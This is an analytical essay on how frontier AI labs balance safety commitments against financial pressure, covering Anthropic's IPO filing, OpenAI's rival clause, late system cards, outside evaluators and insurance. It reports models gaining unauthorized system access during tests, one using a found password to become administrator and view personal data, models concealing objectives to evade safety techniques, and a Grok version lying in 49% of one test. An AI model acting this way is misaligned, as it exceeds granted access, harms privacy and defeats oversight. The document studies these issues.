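Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence. Anthropic didn't say in that sentence how likely it thought these risks were, or whether its leaders shared the concerns. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that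 AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

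Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards are incomplete, and that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said its ability to measure whether the models behave as intended "may decline as a result". It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, which is the kind of harm the gamble view is about.

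According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A separate trust can elect most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore couldn't easily force Anthropic to put profit first.

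But the duty to balance these interests doesn't set a minimum level of safety. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Investors learn that the two aims can conflict, but not which one Anthropic would prioritize. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because such sacrifices worry investors.

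### Whether Anthropic needs AI that improves itself

Mowshowitz goes further and reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, the company's commercial future depends on a capability it considers especially dangerous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

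The passages that news outlets quoted from the prospectus support only part of this. According to Nolan, Anthropic said its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Ortutay reports a warning that AI progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Huxiu lists self-improving AI among the safety risks in the filing. Together with the statement about needing the best models, these passages make Mowshowitz's interpretation plausible. But Anthropic does not say in any of them that it will lose to its rivals without self-improving AI, so that part remains his interpretation.

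Even if he is right, Anthropic could lose to rivals without closing. It could keep selling its existing models for a while, although its computing contracts would make that hard to sustain.

### Why a list of risks reveals so little

US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the important risks. Investors can sue if the prospectus leaves one out, and an extra warning does the company little harm, so its lawyers have good reason to include even unlikely risks.

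Careful lawyers would include a catastrophe warning in Anthropic's prospectus whether its managers privately put the chance at 0.1% or at 20%. Investors who considered those two estimates equally likely before reading the warning should still consider them equally likely afterward. The length of the list of risks isn't much better evidence. Mills reports that Anthropic used 69,800 words on risks and Meta used 15,600 in its own prospectus. Anthropic may have been more candid, but it may also have had a more dangerous product or more cautious lawyers.

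The account of the four models is more informative because it describes events that others can check. Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing failure while under pressure to impress investors, which seems to count against the gamble view. But omitting the failure could have exposed the company to lawsuits, so the disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic would have been as open without a legal duty.

The law also affects whose losses a company discloses. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) points out that the prospectus presents harm to other people as a possible cost to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of human skills. Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risk could be used against it in court. Chakravorti proposes that the company publish a second document about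 the risks to everyone else.

Neither document would show how Anthropic weighs those risks when it decides whether to release a model. To learn that, outsiders would need to see what the company did in a case where the danger and the commercial gain were both large.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's safety rules also take competitors' actions into account. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

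OpenAI set four conditions for the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

These conditions make the clause narrower than the change Anthropic made in February 2026. OpenAI can use it only if a rival has released a dangerous system, not just because rivals are moving quickly. The public announcement would also let others object. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and the word "meaningfully" leaves a lot of room for judgment.

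Suppose 1,000 criminals want help with a cyberattack, and 100 of them succeed by using a rival's unprotected model. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, another five would succeed. OpenAI could reasonably call that a small increase. But if four labs reasoned the same way, there would be 20 more successful attacks, and each lab would still think it had added very little.

OpenAI needed money when it loosened its safety rules, but it had announced a $40 billion funding round only two weeks before. Anthropic also loosened its rules soon after raising a lot of money. This timing doesn't fit the idea that companies give up safety rules when their cash runs low. New money can bring higher expectations, as with the metal mines that had more injuries when metal prices rose. But frontier labs raise money so often that the timing could easily be a coincidence.

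Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. Anthropic made much the same reservation in October 2024, as did OpenAI in April 2025, even though Google has the richest parent company.

### Late reports from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and offered it free to the public within days. It did not publish a model card (its name for a system card) until about three weeks after the release. The card was six pages long, and critics complained that it contained too little about safety tests. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

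Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it had tested the model's safety. But the label did not change what the public could do with the model. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on all significant new models. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking a similar commitment from an international summit in Seoul.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, also without a system card, and didn't publish one until August 20, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called this irresponsible, though they worked for its competitors. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for completing a safety framework, and published that in August too.

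Both labs said they had run safety tests, so the delays are evidence only about disclosure. Without the reports, outsiders couldn't tell whether either lab had tested too little or ignored what it found.

| Lab and date | Financial position | What changed or came late |
|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2025 | Parent made about $100 billion in profit the year before | First model card came about three weeks late |
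| OpenAI, April 2025 | Heavy losses, but a new $40 billion funding round | Requirements could change if a rival released a dangerous system |
| xAI, July 2025 | Reportedly spending about $1 billion a month; had just raised $10 billion | System card came six weeks late |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Had just raised $30 billion | Dropped its general promise to pause on its own |

xAI was the closest of the four to running out of money. Its new $10 billion would have lasted about ten months at that rate, although it could have cut spending, and Musk had other sources of money. Its report was also later than Google's, as the belief and gamble views would lead us to expect. But a difference of three weeks between two companies proves little. xAI was only two years old, and its leaders may simply have cared less about such reports.

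By November 2025, Google and xAI were both publishing a report when they released a major model, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro and xAI for Grok 4.1. But the standards a model had to meet could still be lenient. xAI had said in its framework that it would keep its models' rate of lying in one test below 50%. One version of Grok 4.1 scored 49%, which was worse than Grok 4 but within the limit.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A lab that published its system cards promptly in late 2026 was therefore obeying the law, so its promptness is weak evidence of what it would have done voluntarily.

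Google's lapse is good evidence for the routine view, at least on disclosure. Neither Google nor its AI unit needed to release Gemini 2.5 Pro in March rather than April to survive. Competition and a convenient label were enough to cause the lapse. The routine view probably holds for promises too, since Google made some of its safeguards depend on what rivals did, as labs without a rich parent had.

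This doesn't rule out an additional effect of financial dependence. A better test would follow one lab as its finances changed. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, giving xAI a parent company that could cover its losses. If xAI has disclosed more since then, the reason might be its new parent or California's law, which had taken effect only a month earlier.

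## Arrangements that separate the safety decision from the need for money

Even with a published safety policy, the people who make the safety decision have jobs, shares or funding that depend on it. Outsiders can take over some of the developer's responsibilities, such as estimating the risk, paying for an accident or stopping a release. Which ones they should take over depends on why developers misjudge or disregard danger.

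### A different remedy for each view

An independent risk estimate would stop the self-deceived company in the first worked example, but not the company that was knowingly gambling. That company would wait only if it had to pay for more than $300 million of the $1 billion of damage, which requires liability backed by insurance or by money set aside. Those rules wouldn't stop the self-deceived company. It thought the chance of an accident was only 2%, so it would expect even full liability to cost less than it gained by releasing.

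If fear for its reputation makes a company careful, the law can help by making harm easier to notice and trace. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. If routines are to blame for poor safety decisions, the company needs different targets and reporting lines. Boeing might have benefited from a rule requiring one named engineer to respond to every "catastrophic" test result before design work continued.

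### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on outside judgment took place in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

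*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on 473 factories, in collaboration with the regulator. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

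Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Most of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the change.

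The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest factories improved. The factories had reason to take an honest report seriously because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the study.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests accuracy pay helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, advisers on a flat fee were still biased toward their clients, so paying auditors from a central fund might not have been enough without the repeat measurements.

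The experiment is strong evidence that independent checks can reduce knowing dishonesty. It says less about sincere mistakes, or about companies fighting for survival.

### How monitoring boards stop drug trials

Large drug trials often keep the results from the company until the end, so its managers can't explain them away while the trial is running. Patients, doctors and managers don't know who is receiving the drug. Only an independent board of doctors and statisticians compares the groups before the end, and it can recommend stopping the trial.

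The board usually agrees on its stopping rules before it sees any results. If it tested the data five times at the usual 5% significance level, it would have about a 14% chance of wrongly finding an effect from a drug that had none. Boards therefore require stronger evidence to stop a trial at early reviews, though they may accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

In December 2006, a board told Pfizer that 82 of the roughly 7,500 patients taking its experimental heart drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in a comparison group of about the same size. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, and its chief executive had praised it to investors two days earlier, but the company stopped the trial and abandoned the drug that weekend.

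Pfizer had many other products, so its case doesn't show what a company with only one drug would do. The company running a trial usually appoints and pays the trial's safety monitoring board. It can legally reject the board's advice, though the FDA might then suspend the trial. US rules require a board only for certain emergency research in which patients can't consent, although many other trials have one.

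### Aircraft certification after the MAX

Congress left Boeing's employees in charge of much of the certification work but gave the FAA more control over them. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA approves each new company representative and assigns them safety advisers, and managers face fines for interfering with the representatives' work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of critical designs.

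The evidence on whether this worked is mixed. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its representatives, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But Boeing still paid the representatives, and managers could still retaliate through pay and decisions about layoffs.

A month before the report, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts. This was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence of whether the new rules improved design approval. Crashes caused by design flaws are so rare that several years without one wouldn't settle the question either.

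The law also came under commercial pressure. From the end of 2022, it would have barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing's chief executive said the company might cancel its largest MAX if Congress didn't change the deadline. Congress lifted the requirement but made Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet. Legal rules can therefore weaken when they become expensive, as Anthropic's voluntary promise to pause did. But Boeing needed a public act of Congress and had to accept other safety requirements in return.

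### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators at Anthropic access like that of employees. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish its results and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from their reports but can't veto publication.

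On November 16, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests detect faults such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its assessment, which can be compared with the terms of METR's work at Anthropic and of the reformed audits in Gujarat.

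| | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who paid | A central fund | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but used Anthropic's models for free | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing |
| What the developer can keep out of the public report | Not applicable; the report went to the regulator | Some non-public information | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
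| Who can act on the findings | The regulator, which can close a factory | Anthropic | OpenAI and a safety committee of its foundation's board |

None of these terms lets an evaluator stop a release. OpenAI comes closest to the drug-trial arrangement, because Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release. But the committee is part of the organization it oversees, and Transluce can only advise the committee.

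Outsiders may also have to wait for results. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI said in September it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is sensible if publication would help criminals exploit a fault, but it could also keep the public from learning of a problem until after a release.

Apollo has some protection against censorship. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, according to the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

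Mowshowitz welcomed the program but said it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

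These restrictions matter because internal messages could show whether employees privately consider a model more dangerous than the company admits. Without those messages, assessors will find it harder to tell whether the company misjudged the danger or knowingly accepted it.

Assessors who take no money from a lab can still depend on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority. Transluce and OpenAI hope to arrange a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. An assessor that wants more access has some reason not to offend the lab, just as auditors in Gujarat's old system had reason not to offend the firms whose repeat business they wanted. But assessors also have reputations to protect, and both METR and Transluce can tell the public when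 redactions seriously affect their conclusions.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Before its staff moved in, METR had found faults in Anthropic's safety reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but objected to the evidence, which relied partly on a small staff survey. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in the survey as a no. This may have been an innocent mistake, but it favored the conclusion Anthropic wanted, and an outsider noticed it.

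METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. One of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation.

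In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the gamble view is right, a developer's private estimates should be worse than its public ones. Anthropic's two estimates were close, but it expressed more doubt in private. METR could show this only because it had access to both versions.

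A third assessment showed the limits of that access. METR spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

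METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking it.

Even full access wouldn't make AI evaluation as reliable as measuring pollution. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. In Gujarat, an engineer could check whether an auditor had told the truth by taking another reading, but two honest AI evaluators may disagree because they interpret the same test differently.

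Evaluators also need access before a model is finished. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. A check at release would come too late to prevent such harms, just as drug approval comes too late to protect patients in the trials.

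### A compulsory wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes legal requirements for frontier labs. They would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site. The government could block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

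The launch-or-wait rule shows why a lab might want a law that makes it wait. In the earlier example, the accident risk is 10% if the lab launches now and 1% if it waits, so owners wait only if their company has more than about a 91% chance of surviving the delay. That chance depends partly on what rivals do, because customers and investors may move to a lab that doesn't wait.

Suppose there are two labs. A lab that waits alone has an 80% chance of surviving, but if both wait, each has a 97% chance. Here, "launching" can also mean using a new model to develop its successor.

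| What the labs do | Each lab's chance of success | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Both launch now | 90% | 19% |
| Only one waits | 79% for the lab that waits, 90% for the other | 11% |
| Both wait | 96% | 2% |

A rule that binds both labs leaves both better off, even if their owners care nothing about other people, while a rule that binds only one makes that lab worse off and leaves most of the danger in place. The US government's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 applied to one lab, so a long delay could have had this effect.

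The labs could promise each other to wait, but a lab would gain by breaking the promise if launching while its rival waited raised the value of success by more than about 7%. An enforceable rule removes that temptation. The rule also has to cover foreign rivals, unless they are too far behind to catch up during the wait.

A wait reduces danger only if developers use the time to find and fix faults. A lab could also still run out of money while waiting. One losing money as fast as OpenAI would need about $13.5 billion to get through a 90-day wait if investors withheld funding until it ended. A poorer lab might close even if every rival waited too.

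This gives some support to the charge that Amodei's plan would entrench established companies. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to serve themselves. Safety assessments can also be much more burdensome for small companies. If they cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue but half that of a company with $100 million in revenue.

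Whether the charge is right depends on whom the law covers. If it covers only companies training the most capable models, smaller developers are exempt and can catch up while the leaders wait. If it covers everyone, established labs gain an advantage. Amodei's company stands to benefit from some versions of the plan, but that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

### Insurance and its limits

Compulsory insurance addresses the gamble view more directly, because the company pays for risk before an accident happens. As with the small oil drillers in Texas, it may also restrain a company that misjudges the danger, since the insurer sets the premium.

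The amount of cover affects whether insurance changes the decision. In the launch-or-wait example, an accident does $20 billion of harm to others. If insurers estimate the risk correctly and charge exactly what they expect to pay out, a policy covering $1 billion would cost $100 million for an immediate launch. Launching would still be worth $1.7 billion to the owners, compared with about $0.59 billion for waiting.

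If the owners had to insure the full $20 billion, launching immediately would cost them $2 billion in premiums and leave them with an expected loss of $0.2 billion. They would therefore wait, as society would prefer. The law would have to require at least about $12.4 billion of cover to change their decision.

This works only if insurers judge the risk well. If they estimated it at 2% instead of 10%, full cover would cost $400 million and the owners would launch. Insurers can learn from thousands of oil spills, but they have no past AI catastrophes to base a premium on. Requiring a company to set aside its own money avoids the need for a premium, but the company would run out of operating money sooner unless investors supplied the extra cash.

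Insurers may also be unable to provide enough cover, as Anthropic warned investors. Nuclear power has a similar problem. American reactor operators have private insurance and a shared fund, which together can pay about $16 billion for an accident. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, almost twelve times as much.

Like the developer, an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount. For the largest dangers, governments would need the power to block training or release even when the developer and its insurer both want to go ahead.
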